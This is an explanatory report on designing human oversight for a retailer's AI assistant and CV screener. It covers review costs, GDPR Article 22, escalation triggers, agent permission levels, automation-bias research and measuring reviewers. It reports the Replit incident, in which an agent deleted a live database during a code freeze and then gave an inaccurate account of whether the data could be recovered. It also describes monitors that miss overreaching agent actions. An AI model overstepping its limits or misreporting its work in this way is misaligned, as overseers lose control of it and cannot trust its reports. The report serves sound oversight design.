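The formula doesn't work for very rare, very large losses. Suppose a wrong answer about a recalled heater leads to a €2 million fire once in a million conversations. Reviewing a conversation would then be worth 0.000001 × 0.6 × €2,000,000, or €1.20, which is less than the €3 it costs. But nobody knows that the rate is one in a million. A clean sample of 600 conversations rules out only rates above about 0.5%, and at that rate a review would be worth €6,000. This range is too wide to show whether review is worthwhile, and averaging also lets savings elsewhere offset a death. The retailer should take the decision away from the assistant. If a customer mentions a recalled product or a burning smell, ordinary code should display the approved safety notice and bring a person into the chat.

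The calculation also fails to protect people's rights. A model that screens applicants might wrongly reject most of those with employment gaps caused by illness. If there are few such applicants, the overall error rate stays low and review appears not to be worthwhile, but they have a right to have a person consider their case regardless of what that costs.

### When the law requires a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Even then, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and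 contest the decision, so an employer that relies on an exception still needs someone who can reconsider the case.

Article 22 can apply even when an employee makes the final decision, though companies used to think this would exempt them. The Court established this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score for a woman who wanted a loan, and a bank refused to lend to her. A bank employee had formally made the decision, but a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the score played a "determining role" in whether she got the loan. Otherwise, it reasoned, the agency would not count as having decided anything, so people would have no protection from it, and the bank could not explain the score because it didn't know how the score worked.

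The retailer both calculates its applicants' scores and decides whom to interview, so that gap doesn't arise in the same way. The reasoning about a determining role probably still applies. Noguera, a data protection expert who wrote an introduction to the judgment, expects the ruling to affect other sectors, possibly including employment, and the GDPR's introductory text gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of an automated decision. If 300 applicants score below 50 points and recruiters invite two of them, the retailer will struggle to show that the recruiters decided, whereas inviting 40 would be some evidence that they did. The proportion isn't conclusive, since independent recruiters would also agree with an accurate score most of the time. A better test is to hide the score for 100 randomly chosen applications and see whether recruiters make similar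 choices without it.

The person who reconsiders a case also needs to know the reasons for the decision. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on the mobile phone case, states that an explanation of an automated decision must enable people to understand and challenge it. A recruiter who sees only a score of "41 out of 100" can't give such an explanation or judge whether the applicant's objection is right.

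It is less clear whether Article 22 covers refunds. Being refused €35 for a kettle is unlikely to affect a customer as much as losing a job would, but refusing money that consumer law entitles the customer to could count as a legal effect. The retailer can largely avoid this question by sending every disputed refusal to a person, as it already promises in the assistant's notice.

Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 in a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the changes. White reported on 22 October, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states had agreed their position and were waiting for the European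 Parliament's. Until both adopt a text, the existing article applies. The UK has already relaxed its version for decisions that don't use sensitive data, but people there can still contest a significant automated decision and ask for a person to review it.

### What can trigger an escalation

Cases such as gift returns go to a person because of their type. For the rest, there must be a way to identify conversations that are likely to contain errors.

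| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, such as a refund above €200 | Every case that meets the condition | Problems nobody thought of |
| The model's confidence | Some cases the model finds difficult | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | Errors that vary from run to run | Errors that recur every time |
| The customer asks for a person | Cases where the customer sees a problem | Customers who believe a wrong answer |

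Rules are the most reliable method, provided they don't depend on the model. Code that reads the gift marker from the order record sends every marked order to staff. But if the assistant has to work out from the conversation that the kettle was a gift, the rule fails whenever the assistant gets that wrong.

A model's confidence is a number that software calculates from the probabilities of the words or that the model writes when asked. The model is calibrated if about 90% of the answers it marks as 90% certain are correct. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy closely before the last stage of training and much less closely afterwards. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a confidence threshold that works today may stop working after the next update.

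Some agents also stop and ask when a request is unclear. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed 500,000 sessions with Anthropic's programming agent and found that it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The agent also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign of some calibration, but warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The number of questions also doesn't measure how many mistakes the agent avoided by asking.

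For the retailer, whether failures are concentrated among low-confidence conversations matters more than whether a confidence score of 90% means exactly a 90% chance of being right. If 2% of conversations fail, a random 2,000 contain about 40 failures. If the 2,000 least confident conversations contain 400 failures, or 20%, reviewing them saves money when a failure costs more than €25. If they contain only 60, or 3%, review saves money only when a failure costs more than €167. The retailer can estimate these figures from its graded conversations, but it will need several months of them to collect enough failures.

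Software can also put the same request to the model five times and escalate it to a person if the answers conflict. Farquhar and colleagues refined this idea in *Nature* in 2024 by grouping answers by meaning, so that "45 days" and "a month and a half" count as agreement. The method can detect errors that vary between answers, but not those that recur every time. If the returns page contains last year's deadline, all five answers will agree on the wrong date. Five runs cost about five times as much as one, so the retailer might reserve them for refusals.

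A customer who asks for a person should always reach one, regardless of the other triggers. But these requests are a poor way to detect errors, because a customer who believes a false deadline, as Jake Moffatt did, has no reason to ask.

### Setting permissions for an agent

An assistant that can issue refunds needs a check on its actions as well as its words. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) distinguish a recommendation from a decision and a decision from its execution, and call for controls at the moment of action. At the retailer, that moment is the tool call, because a promise of €500 may create a legal problem but no money moves until the software calls the payment tool.

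The programming agent Claude Code has a similar arrangement, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. Reading and searching files need no approval. Edits inside the current project don't either, because developers can review them and restore the old version. Other actions, such as running most commands or contacting outside services, go to a second model that can block them. The retailer could set these levels:

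| Level | Examples | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up this customer's orders | None beyond logging |
| Make a change that staff can undo | Create a return label, add a note | Logging and spot checks |
| Pay within limits | Refund up to €200 to the original card | Code enforces the limits |
| Anything larger | Refund €600, or refund 100 customers at once | A person approves |
| Never | Delete orders, pay a new bank account | The agent has no access |

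Limits on single payments are easy to get around. Someone who can't get €600 at once may get €150 four times, so the retailer also needs a limit per customer and a daily total. If the assistant normally refunds 500 items a day at an average of €35, it pays out about €17,500. With a daily limit of €25,000, a fraudster who finds a phrase that makes the assistant grant refunds can take about €7,500 on a normal day before payments stop. The code that enforces these limits has to run outside the model, so that nothing written in a conversation can change it.

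Claude Code's second model uses a fast filter to flag suspicious actions, then a slower check to examine only those actions. The filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. But they missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The checking model doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot lead it to allow a bad action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system hands over to a person.

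In the later test with 1,053 testers, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers had rejected only six, or about 5%. A person who reviews what an automatic check has passed may therefore add very little, and the d in the formula should be the share of the remaining errors that this person would catch. Anthropic still doesn't recommend replacing careful human review with the check where the stakes are high.

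### Approving steps, approving plans and interrupting

People rarely refuse when they are asked to approve every step. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but together with the testers' results it suggests that many people approve by habit. By June 2026, 62% of users had also bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands at least once.

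Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents before starting work. They may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but the rejection rate suggests that they read the plans. A plan also comes only once per task, so asking for approval takes much less time.

Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. The paper recommends that designers add friction at strategic points instead of interrupting people constantly. A retailer can make a plan binding by having its software permit only the payments in the plan. If a manager approves a plan to refund 120 buyers of a recalled heater €45 each, the software allows one refund on each of those 120 orders, up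 to a total of €5,400, and rejects any other payment unless the manager approves it.

Users change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's usage data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in.

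That is plausible, but the data don't show that the new approach is safer. People who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. People interrupted to add technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In a separate comparison of sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen the setting themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

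A person can interrupt an action only if they have time to react. A developer can stop an agent halfway through 40 minutes of programming, but a refund takes about a second. The retailer can give a supervisor time by holding refunds above €100 for 30 minutes. A supervisor who sees 20 identical claims arrive can then cancel the refunds without using the emergency switch that stops the whole assistant.

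Few actions need a person's approval. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of almost a million sampled tool calls were irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. A model classified the calls, and half of them came from software development, where changes are unusually easy to undo. The retailer's share of irreversible actions is probably higher, because its assistant sends messages and money all day.

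### Replit's deleted database, July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, a service that builds software from written instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them.

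As far as the published accounts show, the freeze and the approval rule were only text given to the model. A model usually follows such instructions, but nothing forces it to, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. An approval prompt protects a database only if the database rejects the command until someone approves it.

The agent's account of the damage was also unreliable. It told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also restored database changes. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is no better evidence of why it deleted the database. In response, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, an agent working on a test version cannot reach customers' data even if it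 ignores every instruction.

The retailer should ask what its assistant could do if it ignored the whole system prompt. The login the assistant uses for orders should let it read only the records of the customer it is talking to. The payment service should reject any refund that exceeds the price of the order or goes to a different card, even if the assistant reports that a manager has approved it. The approval should come from the manager's own account, because an agent that can write "approved" in a field can approve its own payments. The screener needs permission to read CVs and store scores, but not to send rejection emails.

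## Making human review catch errors

A person who receives a case from the system has to notice any errors in it and be able to correct them. The AI Act makes this a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as the screener, from 2 December 2027.

### What the Act expects of an overseer

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the amended text of the provision, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people who do this must be able to:

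- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

In the European Commission's copy, Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The retailer is both provider and deployer of its screener, so it must build a display that shows which parts of a CV affected the score, and it must let recruiters invite a low-scoring applicant without asking permission.

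Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law requires the provider to make awareness of automation bias possible, although the bias arises in the deployer's office, where workload and management affect it. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on a machine requires knowing what the right decision would have been. They suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias.

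CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. It divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other clauses cover how quickly a person must react, what to do when reviewers are overloaded, and how functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output should work. The draft appeared in Germany on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. Like the European draft on logging, it creates no presumption of compliance yet.

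### Whether people can do it

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's research centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to each choose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or played a game of trust, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well. One group chose without AI, a second saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

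The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Those who worked alone tended to favour women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality gap. Yet even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the advice. Frequent disagreement is therefore poor evidence that oversight works, since reviewers can overrule a system often and still pass on its bias.

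The systems in that experiment were simple statistical models, and the stakes were a few euros. People may defer much more in other settings. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring study in which people selected equally across groups when they had no AI advice, but chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time when they had its advice.

The most direct tests with language models have involved doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice. The scores cover all six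 cases, so the drop on the three faulty ones was probably larger. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may not have seen the errors.

All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped. But these doctors had more preparation than most employers will give a reviewer, and they still missed errors despite knowing that the AI could be wrong.

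Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A refund assistant that is right all morning may similarly lead the person checking it to accept its later errors.

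### Why a reviewer can make a good system worse

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports their finding that, on average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Working together tended to improve performance when the person was the stronger partner and worsen it when the AI was.

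The arithmetic of review explains how this can happen. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of wrong decisions and mistakenly overrules 5% of sound ones. With the failure rates from the retailer's audit, 1,000 cases of each kind turn out like this:

| | Wrong before review | Errors caught | Sound decisions spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift returns | 200 | 140 | 40 | 100 |
| Other returns | 30 | 21 | 49 | 58 |

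The same reviewer halves the errors in one queue and nearly doubles them in the other. At these rates, review reduces the number of errors only when more than about 6.7% of decisions are wrong. Review can still be worthwhile below that level if a missed error does much more harm than a mistaken correction.

Vaccaro's studies mostly predate today's language models, but later trials follow a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them. In the first, from 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, it raised their scores on decisions about patient care but made them slower. In the third, from 2026, doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, but were not shown to do better than the AI alone. As models improve, their remaining mistakes become rarer and often harder to see, which makes reviewing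 their output harder.

### Two arguments that oversight can do harm

In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. Because the policies assume that they can, he argued, requiring a human check makes it easier to justify a system that nobody should have approved. It also lets the agency and the vendor blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green wants the burden of proof reversed, so that an agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that its proposed form of oversight works before using either.

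*Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article on the psychology of oversight, describes strong evidence that people accept an AI system more readily when a human is involved, but much weaker evidence that the human reduces the system's risks. Applicants who read that "a recruiter decides" may therefore trust the retailer's screener more than they should.

A reviewer who can change the outcome does more than find errors. A recruiter with that power can listen to an applicant's account of a gap in employment, explain the decision and take responsibility for it. That is one reply to doubts about human review, but a better one is to measure whether the review works, as Green proposes. A company can do this with far less effort than a government reform would take.

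Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing an agent itself makes people worse at overseeing it. The more the agent does alone, the less its user practises the task and follows what is happening, so the user is less prepared when the agent fails. They also describe a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents trained on those approvals may learn to write smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny.

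Mitchell and colleagues address the possible objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan. This reply is reasonable, but much of their evidence comes from programmers' own reports and from studies of other tasks, such as essay writing. They offer no experiment that follows the same overseers over months and measures how many errors those overseers catch.

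The closest evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign the technology at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

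### Where review has worked

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a software fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information, including what the caller had said, whereas a reviewer who sees only the assistant's summary of a conversation has nothing to compare it with.

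An accurate model can be valuable and do little harm even when reviewers miss most of its errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested an image model in 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists corrected 477 diagnoses they had got wrong unaided, and switched from a correct diagnosis to the model's wrong one in only 12 readings (0.2%). But the model was wrong in just 120 readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist's final answer matched its mistake. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without help.

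### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

A reviewer who sees the assistant's decision first tends to look for reasons to agree with it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews earlier research, reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. The retailer's review screen could show the customer's request, the order and the returns policy, and reveal the assistant's decision only after the reviewer has entered their own. If the two decisions match, the reply goes out. If they differ, the reviewer chooses between them or asks a colleague.

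Having reviewers answer before they see the model's answer doesn't always stop them from deferring to it when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions on skin conditions before and after seeing a language model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but when a doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer only 64.6% of the time.

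The order in which the reviewer and the AI give their opinions may also matter less than one would expect. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, the 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues that *AI Consilium* summarizes, tested AI as both a first and a second opinion, and both arrangements helped. Users may dislike having to decide before they see the AI's answer, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and it takes longer. The retailer could require this only for refusals and low-scoring applicants, where agreeing with a wrong answer does the most harm. Deciding first also leaves a record of the reviewer's judgment before the AI could influence it.

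### Which explanations help

Showing sources helps reviewers when the source is right and misleads them when it only looks right. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors also judged whether each cited source supported the model's answer:

| Situation | No source seemed to support the model | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor adopts the model's answer | 34.0% | 76.9% |
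| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor keeps own answer | 92.0% | 34.8% |

The last figure comes from only 23 decisions, in 15 of which the doctor gave up a correct answer. The researchers also didn't choose at random which answers seemed well supported, so some doctors may have found the model persuasive first and then read its sources generously. Still, the retailer should assume that a quotation from the returns policy makes a wrong refusal harder to catch, particularly if the passage is genuine but applies to a different kind of purchase.

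The form of an explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the rest saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms.

| Form of advice | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
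|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points, not significant | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | +2.5 points, not significant | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

A list of alternatives made radiologists much more likely to accept a wrong first choice, even though such a list looks cautious. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is less certain than the table suggests, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps. The advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where all three forms were equally right or wrong, but it remained after a statistical adjustment for the quality of the advice.

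*Trusting the Tool* reports from earlier research that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a reviewer can check "Delivered 26 April, returned after 38 days, gifts allowed 45" against the order and the policy in seconds, but can't easily check "This applicant is a weaker match for the team." Highlighting part of an image often doesn't make the output easy to check either. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI cut accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. An explanation that makes checking easy doesn't have to give the model's real reason, as long as it contains claims that the reviewer can verify.

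Warnings about particular cases can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 trained doctors had access to ChatGPT suggestions, with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, so the other models may have spotted them more easily than the mistakes that models make naturally and often share. A green light on a wrong refusal could be worse than no light, so the retailer should test the traffic light on errors from its own audits.

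### Pace, shifts and practice without AI

People who watch for rare events soon start to miss them. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. The testers of Anthropic's programming agent showed a similar decline within a session. Airports therefore limit how long staff look at X-ray images, commonly to 20 minutes at a stretch.

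No comparable research establishes how long someone can review refunds effectively. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, but they draw these proposals from other fields. The retailer could start by limiting each reviewer to ten cases an hour, which matches the six minutes it allowed for each case, and having reviewers change tasks every 45 minutes. It can then compare how many errors reviewers catch early and late in a shift, but collecting enough errors will take time. If reviewers catch 20 of 25 known errors in the first half and 15 of 25 in the second, the difference of 20 percentage points could still be due to chance. With 100 known errors in each half and the same percentages, the difference would be convincing.

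To give reviewers practice without AI, the retailer could hide the assistant's decision completely in one gift return out of ten, chosen at random. At 2,000 cases a month, reviewers would decide 200 themselves. This keeps them familiar with the policy and breaks up the routine of approving. The retailer also learns how accurate they are alone, which it has to know before it can tell whether they do better with the assistant.

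### Authority to overrule

Reviewers who have the right to overrule a system may never do so. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), explains that operators may hesitate because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to be right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. The 13 professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed after their experiment saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer instructions on when to override the AI.

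How managers measure reviewers' work may matter more than what the policy permits reviewers to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. In a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in 2000, students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. A target of 80 cases a day instead makes reviewers answerable for the number of cases they finish.

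At the retailer, overruling the assistant should take no more clicks than agreeing with it. If staff have to write a reason only when they overrule it, they will soon learn that agreeing is quicker. The retailer should ask for a short reason in both cases, and treat an override that was reasonable at the time as good work even if it proves wrong. Mitchell and colleagues add that whoever reviews an output should not benefit from its approval. For example, a recruiter who gets a bonus for filling vacancies quickly benefits from trusting the scores.

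### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that the retailer places in the review queue to test whether reviewers catch it. It solves the difficulty that Laux and Ruschemeier describe, because the right answer is known in advance. The best seeds are copies of mistakes from past audits, such as a refusal that ignores the gift marker, with the names and order numbers changed. Software has to hold back the seeded reply whatever the reviewer decides, so that no customer receives it.

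Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 50 seeded errors. Their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. The cost formula for human review uses this rate, but 50 seeded errors give only a fairly rough estimate of it.

A catch rate alone can also mislead, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. The retailer therefore also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of sound decisions that a reviewer overrules. Two experienced colleagues can establish which decisions were sound by independently checking a random sample. If reviewers overruled 20 of 400 sound decisions, the false-alarm rate would be 5%.

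Langer, Baum and Schlicker, in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory for combining the two rates. The theory separates how well someone can tell errors from sound decisions, called sensitivity or d′, from how readily that person raises an objection. (For a judge model, "sensitivity" meant the catch rate alone.) It assumes that each case gives the reviewer an impression of wrongness, that these impressions follow a bell curve for sound cases and another, further along the scale, for errors, and that the reviewer objects above some threshold. Then

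d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here it is 0.524 − (−1.645), or about 2.17. The position of the threshold is

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

which gives 0.56. A positive value means that the reviewer leans towards approval. Four invented reviewers show why both numbers matter:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
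|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aino | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Ben | 90% | 25% | 1.96 | −0.30 |
| Carla | 30% | 0.5% | 2.05 | 1.55 |
| Dev | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.28 |

Aino, Ben and Carla are about equally good at recognising wrong decisions. Carla catches so few errors because she objects only when she is almost certain, and clearer instructions or more authority might fix that. Dev objects to sound and wrong decisions equally often, so his reviews add nothing, and telling him to be stricter would only produce more false alarms. He needs training, better information on his screen or different work.

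The best threshold depends on how many errors are in the queue. Assume again that a missed error costs €200 and a mistaken correction €50. In 2,000 gift returns with 400 wrong decisions, Aino would miss 120 errors and wrongly change 80 correct decisions, while Ben would miss 40 and wrongly change 400. Both would cost the retailer €28,000. If a new version of the assistant cut the errors to 60, Aino's mistakes would cost about €8,500 and Ben's about €25,500. Reviewers should therefore become more reluctant to object after each big improvement in the assistant.

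These figures are too uncertain for ranking colleagues. With 50 seeds and 400 sound cases, the margin of error on Aino's d′ is about ±0.4, which is larger than her lead over Ben. If someone catches all the seeds or raises no false alarms, the formula gives infinity, so analysts usually add 0.5 to the numbers of catches and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of seeds and sound cases.

Seeding can also change the catch rate it is meant to measure. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Adding 50 seeded errors to 2,000 gift returns with 400 real errors makes little difference. Adding them to a queue with 20 real errors more than triples the number of errors, so the measured catch rate will probably be too high.

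The retailer shouldn't replace this test with a survey. The pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

To test human review of the screener, the retailer can write CVs for invented applicants who clearly qualify, attach low scores and see whether recruiters invite them. This won't reveal discrimination, because a recruiter who reads one CV at a time can't see a pattern across hundreds. Somebody has to compare the overrides by group, for instance to see whether recruiters override low scores more often for men than for equally qualified women. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance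 and possible biases, which the professionals in the experiment said they lacked.

### Signs of rubber-stamping in the records

Between tests, the request records show whether reviewers are still reading. Each sign has an innocent explanation that the retailer should rule out first.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Approvals take less time than reading the case would | The reviewer knows this type of case well |
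| Complicated cases take no longer than simple ones | The screen already separates out the difficult part |
| Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same | The reviewer has become more skilled |
| Overrides become rarer during a shift or over several months | The assistant has improved, which the monthly audit can confirm |
| The reviewer never opens the order or the CV | The review screen shows the same information |
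| Requests for more information stop, even in high-value cases | The retrieved documents have become more complete |
| Many approvals carry the same reason, word for word | The form offers standard phrases |
| Seeded errors get through | The seeds were unrealistic or ambiguous |

Mitchell and colleagues propose several of these measures but warn that they amount to surveillance at work, and that a manager may later use the data to judge performance. They also warn that reviewers can learn to satisfy a metric without checking the case properly, for example by leaving it open for two minutes before approving it. The retailer should tell staff that it seeds errors and keeps these records, consult their representatives where the law requires it, and report results for teams instead of individuals. If reviewers start to miss seeded errors, the retailer should check the queue and the shift plan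 before considering whether anyone is at fault.

### Deloitte Australia's invented references

In July 2025 the Australian government published a review of a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. It had commissioned the review from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited a colleague's book he had never heard of, and the book did not exist. The review also contained other invented academic references and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

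Deloitte's corrected version, published in October, disclosed the use of a language model, GPT-4o, and cut the list of references from 141 to 127. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

The published accounts don't explain who at Deloitte or the department checked the references, if anyone did. A reader could hardly have caught the false ones by judging their plausibility, since the authors were real and the titles suited their fields. Rudge had independent information because he knew the colleague's work, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did about their cases. Anyone else would have had to look the sources up. If the 14 references that disappeared were all false, checking 25 at random would have had about a 94% chance of exposing at least one, and would have taken perhaps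 an hour or two.

When the retailer records the review of a recall page, the reviewer should also note which sentence in each cited source supports the claim.

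## Responding when something goes wrong

Audits and reviewers will miss some faults, so the retailer needs a written procedure for the day one of them reaches customers. Suppose a developer changes the order-lookup tool so that it returns only the first delivery date. If an order arrives in two parcels, the assistant now counts the returns period from the first, and refuses customers who still have time to send back something from the second. The retailer would work through eight steps:

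1. **Detect.** Three customers complain about the same kind of refusal in one morning.
2. **Classify.** The shift supervisor checks the complaints against a list of triggers and finds that this is a serious incident.
3. **Contain.** The supervisor sends every refusal on an order with several deliveries to staff.
4. **Preserve evidence.** An engineer copies the faulty version and the affected conversations, and suspends the automatic deletion of logs.
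5. **Notify.** The supervisor informs the head of customer service, and a lawyer checks whether an authority has to know.
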